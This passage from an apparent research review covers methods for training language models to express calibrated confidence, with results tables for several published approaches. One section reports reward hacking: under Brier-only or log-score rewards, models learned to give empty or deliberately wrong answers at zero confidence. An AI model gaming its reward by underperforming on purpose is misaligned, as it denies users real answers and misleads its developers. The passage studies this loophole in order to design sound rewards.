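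For each of these sub-tasks in the training set, GPT-3 answered 100 questions, and the percentage it got right became the confidence label for all 100. If it got 44 right, all 100 examples ended with "Confidence: 44%", including the 56 with wrong answers. This produced about 10,000 examples, all involving addition or subtraction.

Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two other sets of questions. Multi-answer questions have many correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy is 65% on these and 21% on the training tasks, so a calibrated model has to raise its confidence. Multiply-divide questions have one correct answer and are somewhat harder than the training set. The table compares the fine-tuned model with several alternatives, including a constant guess, which assigns every question the same confidence, chosen because it scored best in training. Squared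 error is the Brier score times 100, and calibration error is closely related to ECE. Lower is better for both.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Written word, fine-tuned | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
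| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Probability of the answer itself, no tuning | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, the written numbers clearly did best, although they were still too low. On Multiply-divide, they did not beat the constant. Their squared error was 15.5, against 15.3 for the constant, and their calibration error was more than twice as large. The constant had an advantage because GPT-3's accuracy on Multiply-divide is close to its accuracy in training. The version that used words beat the constant on both sets, but on Multiply-divide the model's token probabilities did even better, without any tuning.

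The "words" were five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", because these worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". The model was therefore learning five categories rather than using the meanings of English words for doubt. Lin and colleagues also checked whether it had learned only crude rules, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. A simple regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 17.7 on Multiply-divide, much worse than the 12.7 for words. On Multi-answer it scored 29.7, hardly worse than the 29.0 for words. With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the tuned model, which is better evidence that it already had a usable signal.

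Each label is the model's average accuracy on a type of question, so it can be misleading for an individual question. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10. If GPT-3 gets 20% of two-digit multiplications right, the label for 10 × 10 is 20%, even though GPT-3 will probably answer it correctly. Stating 20% for a correct answer gives a squared error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, whereas a model that recognised the question as easy could have stated a confidence near 100% and had almost no error.

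The same flaw can make further training harmful. If a type has two questions and the model gets one right, both receive the label 50%. A model that stated 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a squared error of zero, but training would pull both numbers towards 50%, where the error is 0.25. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this. After about 2,700 examples, the model kept getting closer to its labels but its squared error on individual questions stopped improving, so they ended training there. Arithmetic questions are also unusually easy to sort into types, whereas it's much less obvious which history questions belong together.

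Repeated attempts at the same question give a finer confidence label. In the graded version of *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues used the share of correct responses among ten attempts as the label and put it before the answer as a number or a phrase. An easy question then gets a high label regardless of neighbouring questions, but the developer has to generate and mark ten responses per question.

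### Whether the single answer was right

One marked response per question can be enough, even though the mark is only "right" or "wrong". Suppose the training set contains ten questions that look alike to the model, and it got seven of them right. If p is the true chance of being right and q is the probability the model gives to "right", the expected value of the ordinary training loss is:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

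The average loss is lowest when q = p, so the model minimizes it by giving "right" a probability of 70% on all ten questions. The usual loss on a yes-or-no label is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Each label is crude, but the errors average out over similar questions, and the model learns which questions are similar instead of relying on the developer's categories.

For *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 and Mistral models answer about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, then graded the answers, using GPT-3.5 for open-ended ones. They then trained a LoRA adapter to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was correct. The confidence is the probability of the "yes" token. This confidence never appears in the response, and the system has to switch between two sets of weights,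 one for answering and one for judging.

About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat the untrained methods on a version of MMLU without answer options, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. The calibration figures probably depend on more labels than that, because Kapoor and colleagues held out another 2,000 answers to adjust the temperature. They also had to penalise the adapter for drifting from the original model's predictions. The penalty lowered the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and barely changed AUROC (70.2% to 71.6%).

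The trained confidence generalized to subjects almost absent from the training data, and it was lower on unanswerable questions. Results on programming were more mixed. On 62 easy coding problems, AUROC rose for all three models tested, from 47–66% to 70–85%. ECE fell from 70.2% to 21.4% for Mistral 7B but rose from 41.0% to 46.4% and from 52.7% to 56.1% for the other two. Even the AUROC gains are uncertain, since Llama 2 7B solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%).

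To find out what the adapter had learned, Kapoor and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the questions could help predict the labels. The adapter trained on this data did surprisingly well, but much worse than the original, so the confidence reflects both how hard the question is and how plausible the answer looks. In another test, Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models have a small advantage in predicting their own successes, but any such advantage here was too small to matter.

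Kapoor and colleagues also showed confidence scores to people, which is rare in this literature. In a study with 181 participants, about 20 for each version, people answered exam questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. They followed the model's answer more often when a trained score was high, and largely ignored scores drawn at random. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did little for average accuracy. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could judge the model's reliability without the scores. Users who don't learn the correct answers may depend on the scores more.

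### Making the model write the number

A confidence that the model writes into its response needs a different loss. If the target is "80", ordinary training treats "79" as no better than "5", because both are simply the wrong token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replace this with a loss that takes account of distance. The model answers, writes "Confidence:", and gives each whole number from 0 to 100 a probability of coming next. Let qᵢ be the probability of the number i, N the top of the scale, and y the outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then:

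loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "20" a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.12. If the answer were right, the original probabilities would give a loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.26, and training would favour "90" instead.

This loss rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately because it is a weighted average of the Brier scores for all the numbers the model might write. The model does best by putting all the weight on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 2/3, it should always write 67%.

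Li and colleagues object to type-level labels because using them means assuming that all the questions in a group are equally hard. They also object to the amount of computation that repeated sampling takes. SaySelf, an earlier method that used it, needed 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions, while ConfTuner needs one response to each of 2,000. The table gives averages across five test sets, before and after tuning. The training questions came from one of these sets, HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

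| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Both measures improved for every model, but accuracy fell slightly on average. It fell more, by 3.2 to 5.7 points, on StrategyQA, whose questions leave the reasoning steps unstated. On that set, Ministral's confidence was also barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.51).

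A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest confidence estimates score best, but not that training will produce them. On HotpotQA, the dataset it trained on, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.42, so its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 42 percentage points on average. The choice of training questions also affects calibration. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA and 0.23 when they trained it on school mathematics.

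The tuned Llama model could also judge another model's answers. Its confidence in GPT-4o's responses had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Like the result with Mistral and Llama 2, this suggests that the training mostly teaches a model to assess answers, whichever model wrote them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

All these labels require someone to know the correct answer. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), needs only the model and a set of questions. It samples ten responses to each question and adds a hedge to each response based on the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. The hedges come from research on how people interpret them, and run from "impossible" (0 to 0.1) through "possible" (above 0.4, up to 0.55)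 and "likely" (above 0.55, up to 0.70) to "certain" (above 0.9).

Suppose the question is who directed a certain film. Seven samples name director A, two name B and one names C.

| Response | Samples | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 7 | 6/9 = 0.67 | "likely" |
| Director B | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | "almost impossible" |
| Director C | 1 | 0/9 = 0 | "impossible" |

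Leaving out the response itself keeps it from counting as evidence for its own answer. Including it would give A an agreement of 0.7, which is still "likely". The method doesn't check whether A really directed the film. All ten responses go into the training set, so the model should keep naming A about 70% of the time and learn to add "likely" when it does.

Eikema and colleagues score faithfulness by comparing how decisive each response sounds with how often the model's other samples agree with it. They subtract the gap between the two from 1, average the results within each of ten bands of agreement, and then average the bands. Perfect faithfulness scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its score in each band equals the agreement there, and the bands are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

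The untuned models, two versions of OLMo 2 and one of Tülu 3, scored 0.52 or 0.53 on the trivia dataset PopQA. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to 0.55–0.59. Tuning them with hedges within the sentence raised their scores to 0.71–0.79, and the largest model did about as well on two datasets not used in training. That model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points on any of the three datasets.

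The tuned model can produce strange sentences, such as one that names a director and calls it "unlikely" that he directed the film. On PopQA, where the larger OLMo model gets only about a quarter of the questions right, 54% of its answers after tuning contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". An agreement of zero means that the model's guesses are scattered, but a reader would take "impossible" to mean that this guess can't be true. "This is only a guess" would be a better description.

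### Numbers or words

In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) argue for expressing uncertainty in words rather than numbers. They say "highly unlikely" is easier to understand than 10%, fits more naturally into a sentence or speech, and leaves room to explain the source of the doubt. They also prefer a hedged answer to an abstention, because a user may find even a doubtful answer useful.

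Chaudhry and colleagues base their labels on both the model's own judgement and marked answers. Google's Gemini 1.0 models first rate each of their answers as true or false, and the probability they give to "true" is the measure Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). Chaudhry and colleagues then correct these probabilities using 1,000 or 2,000 marked answers, depending on the dataset. For example, if answers rated 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.75. They convert the corrected probability into a phrase using a table based on a survey. The tuned models were well calibrated on new questions from two trivia datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the models' ratings of their own answers were too poor for the correction to fix, and Chaudhry and colleagues left the dataset out of the tuning.

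Words have the disadvantage that people interpret them differently, and the tables that convert them to probabilities differ too. "Likely" stands for 0.75 to 0.86 in the table that Chaudhry and colleagues use and for 0.55 to 0.70 in the one that Eikema and colleagues use. A model tuned on the lower range and scored on the higher one would look about 18 points overconfident whenever it used "likely". Both groups scored their model with the same table that supplied its training phrases, so the results don't show how well readers who interpret those phrases differently would understand it.

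Models seem to learn to hedge in words about as easily as in numbers. Eikema and colleagues trained a version that predicts agreement as a number, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA, against 0.78 for hedges written into the answer. Some of that small difference may arise because a number doesn't have to be interpreted the way a phrase does. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages and then asked it for ordinary hedges, which GPT-4o converted into numbers. The average ECE was 0.148, worse than the 0.108 for written percentages but better than the 0.191 for the untuned model's hedges.

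Findings differ on where in a response the model should state its confidence. Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration by placing the confidence phrase after the answer, and suggest that a phrase written earlier influences which answer follows. Li and colleagues also found that stating confidence after the answer worked better, with an ECE of 0.108 against 0.177 for stating it first. But Eikema and colleagues got more faithful results from hedges woven into the response, often before the answer itself, than from a sentence added at the end. They think woven-in hedges may be easier to learn because they are more natural. Both findings could be right, since Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness and the others measured calibration.

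### Long answers

A single confidence level makes little sense for a biography with twenty claims, five of them false, because the user needs to know which five to doubt. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called UNIT. GPT-4o splits each human-written training response into separate claims. UNIT then scores the uncertainty of each claim using the token probabilities of the model being trained, Llama 3.1 8B. It leaves the response unchanged and adds a "reflection" at the end that lists the most uncertain quarter of the claims. That share is fixed regardless of how much the model knows, like the even split in R-Tuning.

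With ordinary tuning on long answers full of obscure facts, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2% as Wu and colleagues increased the training data from a tenth of the set to all of it. Removing the unfamiliar claims from the data made the model more truthful, but GPT-4o judged its answers less helpful. UNIT therefore keeps the uncertain claims and warns the user about them. It did not significantly change truthfulness or helpfulness. Doubtful claims are as common as before, and the user still has to check them.

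Wu and colleagues measured the warnings by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of uncertain claims that the reflection lists and the share of certain claims that it omits. A reflection that lists nothing scores 50%. The tuned models scored between 59% and 72%, apart from one whose training data contained only 171 modified examples. When the researchers counted false claims instead of uncertain ones, the scores fell to between 50% and 55%. This is partly due to the underlying uncertainty score, since even the best possible cut-off on it reaches only about 62%. The models had learned to report some of their uncertainty, but users could learn very little from those reports about which claims were false.

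### Faithful or accurate

Because of that gap, training can aim for faithful calibration, where stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty, or ordinary calibration, where it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model gives the same answer on all ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and 70 of its answers are correct. A faithful model would call all 100 answers "certain", including the 30 errors, for a Brier score of 0.30, while a calibrated one would state 70% each time and score 0.21. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

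One argument for faithfulness is that making a model's beliefs accurate and reporting them are separate tasks. Earlier training, or a search tool, should make the beliefs accurate, and the tuning should then teach the model to report them without changing them. Training on correctness can blur the two tasks by adding new knowledge and altering the model's answers. Calibration is also measured across a whole set of answers, so a model can achieve it by stating its average accuracy every time, whereas a faithful model has to report its uncertainty about each answer separately. In practice, developers can train for faithfulness on questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as forecasts, and users who see a faithful "possibly" can tell that asking again may well produce a different answer.

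The case for accuracy is that users mostly want to know whether the answer is right, and care about the model's internal state only as a clue to that. In the models people use, that state is often a poor clue. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning starts from instruction-tuned models, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among samples is no longer well calibrated in these models. A model trained to report that agreement faithfully therefore passes the error on to the user.

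However, training on correctness can't give a model information it lacks about which of its answers are right. On TruthfulQA, ConfTuner cut Llama's ECE from 0.38 to 0.20 but raised its AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.57. Llama became less confident overall, but its confidence scores were only slightly better at separating correct answers from misconceptions.

When developers can mark some answers right or wrong, accuracy seems the better target for anyone who has to act on the result. Training for accuracy can still use the model's own uncertainty. The correction that Chaudhry and colleagues apply to P(True) could in principle also be applied to agreement among samples, so that "likely" would mean that answers with this much agreement are usually right. Reinforcement learning can train for either target. Lin and colleagues considered it the more principled way to train for accuracy, with rewards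 from a proper scoring rule, but they chose supervised tuning partly because it was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

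## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

ConfTuner scores a model's stated confidence against whether the answer is correct, but it trains only the confidence number. Reinforcement learning can apply the same idea to the whole response. The model reasons, answers and states its confidence. A program then marks the answer right or wrong, and a formula computes a reward from the mark and the confidence. Training on this reward can improve the answer and the confidence together.

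Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it favours guessing, as most benchmarks do.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a second term to the RLVR reward and call the result RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. Then:

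reward = y − (q − y)²

The first term is the RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. A correct answer stated with 0.9 confidence receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 0.9 confidence and −0.01 at 0.1.

Now suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

expected reward = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

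The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model gets the highest expected reward, p², by stating its true chance of success. If p is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.64, stating 1 gives 0.60, and stating 0.5 gives 0.55. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The incentive to be exact is weak, though. Overstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the expected reward by only 0.04, while the rewards for a right and a wrong answer can differ by 1 or more.

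### When a wrong answer pays better

The reward needs the correctness term. Under the Brier score alone, a model whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being right expects to earn −p(1 − p). This is zero, the highest possible score, whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and it is much easier to be wrong on purpose. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. Kalai and colleagues had this case in mind when they objected to calibration error as a measure of hallucination.

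Adding a point for correctness does not rescue every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score pays ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the extra point, an honest answer earns on average:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model would earn more (ln 1 = 0) by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that this holds whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65.

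Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding the problem. At a given confidence q, the scoring rule may penalise a right answer more than a wrong one, and the reward for correctness must be at least as large as that difference. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so one point is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough. The relative weight of the two terms also matters. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty but still gives one point for correctness, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

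To test whether models find this loophole, Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept predicting and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA questions, however, the model trained with the log score did not collapse into giving invalid answers, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score.

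Tan and colleagues did find the problem on real questions, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. They modified HotpotQA by removing two source paragraphs at random from each question, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. DeepMath is a set of math problems. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
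|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 38.0 |
| The same with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| The same with the log penalty divided by 5.3 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 40.6 |

With the log reward, the model kept about a third of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and a tenth on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. On the original HotpotQA, where it got about two thirds of the questions right, the same reward lowered its accuracy by only one point. Dividing the log penalty by 5.3 removes the incentive to give up when the chance of success is above 1 in 203, and Tan and colleagues saw no sign of the model giving up with that version.

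A reward that is safe in theory can still give poor results, because the proofs describe the best strategy and training may not find it. Tan and colleagues prove that another reward, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, never favours a wrong answer. But the model trained with it answered only 22.6% of the medium DeepMath problems correctly, compared with 39.4% for the model trained with the correctness reward.

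RLCR's reward is also related to the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues. These give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and −t/(1 − t) for an error, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds the threshold, averaging the rubric's score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight 2(1 − t), gives the RLCR reward. That reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with different tolerances for error, without anyone having to choose a threshold in advance.

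### Results on the training task

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. In each response, the model wrote its reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more probable.

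They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions that included all the evidence, and on six tests outside the training task, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answer was correct, given that answer and the model's reasoning.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unseen accuracy | Unseen ECE | Unseen AUROC |
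|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, with almost no loss of accuracy given the margin of error of about three points on each accuracy figure. The RLVR model is an easy baseline to beat, because its scores match those of a model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. RLVR never trained it to state a confidence, so the researchers obtained one by adding a prompt to the end of its response.

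Part of the improvement could have come from the written analysis rather than the reward, so Damani and colleagues tested each separately. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and a developer who wants short responses can skip the analysis and keep much of the benefit.

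A classifier, the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the separate adapter that Kapoor and colleagues trained, was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA. After training on mathematics problems instead, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, and both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR performed better outside the training task, especially on AUROC, and it needs one large model where the classifier needs two. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR's confidence estimates benefit from sharing internal representations with the answer, or from having to adjust as the model improves during training, but they did not test these explanations.

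In the mathematics runs, the model's analyses were vague and rarely mentioned a specific step of the solution. To improve them, the researchers added a supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning, using 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier. But accuracy on unseen tasks dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 52.5% for RLVR.

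The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. This had made the drop in accuracy look like forgetting. Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction not to put numbers in the answer space for non-mathematical questions, brought accuracy back to 49.8%. With the new prompt, the ECE on unseen tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.21, still better than the 0.25 for plain RLCR.

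### What carries over to other tasks

On the six unseen tests, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, less than half of RLVR's 0.46 but seven times RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA.

| Unseen test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | RLVR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
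| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where it was about as accurate as on HotpotQA. Its ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA must come mostly from overconfidence, since it got only 12% right, while its ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA must come mostly from underconfidence, since it got 91% right. The model seems to have carried over a typical level of confidence from its training task and adjusted it too little for easier and harder tests. RLVR did better on CommonsenseQA only because its usual near-certain confidence suited an easy test.

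The ordering of the confidence scores transferred better than their level. RLCR's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74 on four of the six tests, but only 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on GPQA. In a system that answers many kinds of question, a higher score therefore usually means an answer is more likely to be right, but a score of 70% can correspond to quite different accuracy in different subjects.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores were consistent with each other. If a question has only one correct answer and the model gives different answers on different attempts, its average confidence scores for those answers should add up to no more than 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unseen tasks, though by less than RLVR's did. The scores still improved accuracy when the researchers sampled several responses and took a vote, because weighting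 each vote by its stated confidence worked better than counting the votes equally.

The method also worked on other models, though not equally well. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR, and the AUROC was 0.58. The model therefore remained badly calibrated on its own training task, and its confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did better on unseen tasks, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.71. Later work applies RLCR to models that take images as input, which raises additional problems.

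### Rewarding only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a few months before RLCR, uses the log score but avoids the problem described above. The model writes its answer first. Training then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10, so the model can't earn more by answering badly. The method also keeps the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when computing the score, because the penalty for a wrong answer at full confidence would otherwise be infinite.

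The log score penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. Before any rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer at 90% confidence is 2.3 under the log score and 0.81 under the Brier score. At 99% confidence, the penalties are 4.6 and 0.98. The log score therefore strongly discourages claims of near-certainty, which untrained models make for most of their answers.

On TriviaQA, the method lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had the same ECE, 0.02, but a lower AUROC, 0.82. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement gave an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.11. This approach also requires many responses to each question, whereas the trained model generates only a few extra tokens. On the same dataset, the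 ECE after training was higher for other models, at 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5 3B.

The trained Llama model was also better calibrated on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE did not improve (0.28 before training and 0.29 after), but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. As with RLCR, training improved the ranking of confidence scores on a new task more reliably than it improved their match to actual accuracy.

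If the answer is held fixed during training, the model doesn't learn to answer any better. That matters little for trivia, where reinforcement learning can't supply missing facts, but more for mathematics, where it greatly improves accuracy. A developer could train for accuracy first and confidence second. Damani and colleagues tried this by starting from their RLVR model and using the Brier score to reward only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA held at 62.0% and the ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that a model already trained with RLVR is a poor starting point because its responses have become too uniform. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which may be why their confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so much better, though the questions were also different.

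### A number at the end or a warning on the way

Confidence that a model states after its answer comes too late to change that answer, so *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a warning that the model writes during its reasoning, when a program could still look something up.

The reward for a stated confidence q is 2q − q² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is the RLCR reward written differently, and the results are a further test of it. On a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, which Guo and colleagues define as a confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They call the confident errors "epistemic" and the rest "aleatoric", but low confidence in a wrong answer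 doesn't make the uncertainty aleatoric, since the model may not have learned the fact. The exact shares are also hard to interpret, because Guo and colleagues define the groups by stated confidence but then describe using a language model to sort the errors by their reasoning alone.

For the warning, the model learns to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seems unreliable. The rewards are:

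| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, its average reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) without the marker and 3.5p with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it gives a higher average reward whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker therefore indicates to the user or program only whether the model's confidence is above or below one threshold. This is less information than a number would give, but it is available earlier. In the trained model's responses, the first marker could appear anywhere.

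Accuracy on six factual datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5% with this training. Much of the rise may reflect better formatting, since the share of responses containing the required line with the final answer grew from 58.9% to 99.9%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker increased from 38.0% to 58.7%.

Guo and colleagues then used the marker, together with a small classifier on the model's internal activations, to decide when to search for more information. On their development set, this system triggered a search for 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training. About 83% of its searches were for wrong answers, but searching every time would have had a similar hit rate, because more than 70% of the trained model's answers on the six test datasets were wrong.

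Training on stated confidence left most of the model's internal representations close to the original and mainly sharpened a pattern that already distinguished likely errors. Training on the marker changed the later layers more. The first result fits the evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that models have a usable signal before anyone trains them to report it.

Both designs require the model to answer. Other researchers reward it for declining, which the next section covers.

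### Rewarding faithful confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train models to express uncertainty faithfully. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), from Yale and Google Research, do this with a method called RLMF in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and they propose that a model that learns to judge its own performance will also perform better.

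After supervised training on the format, the model writes each response as a series of sentences with a confidence score for each. The researchers sample several responses to a question and estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how well the responses agree. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, ordinary calibration and format. As in RLCR, training favours responses that score above their group's average.

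RLMF then adds a second question. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the researchers compare the prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage over the group by 1 + Z. Suppose three of the four scores in the response are faithful, a share of 0.75. If the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and that part of the advantage doubles. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and that part is multiplied by 1.75. Responses with below-average faithfulness do not get this adjustment.

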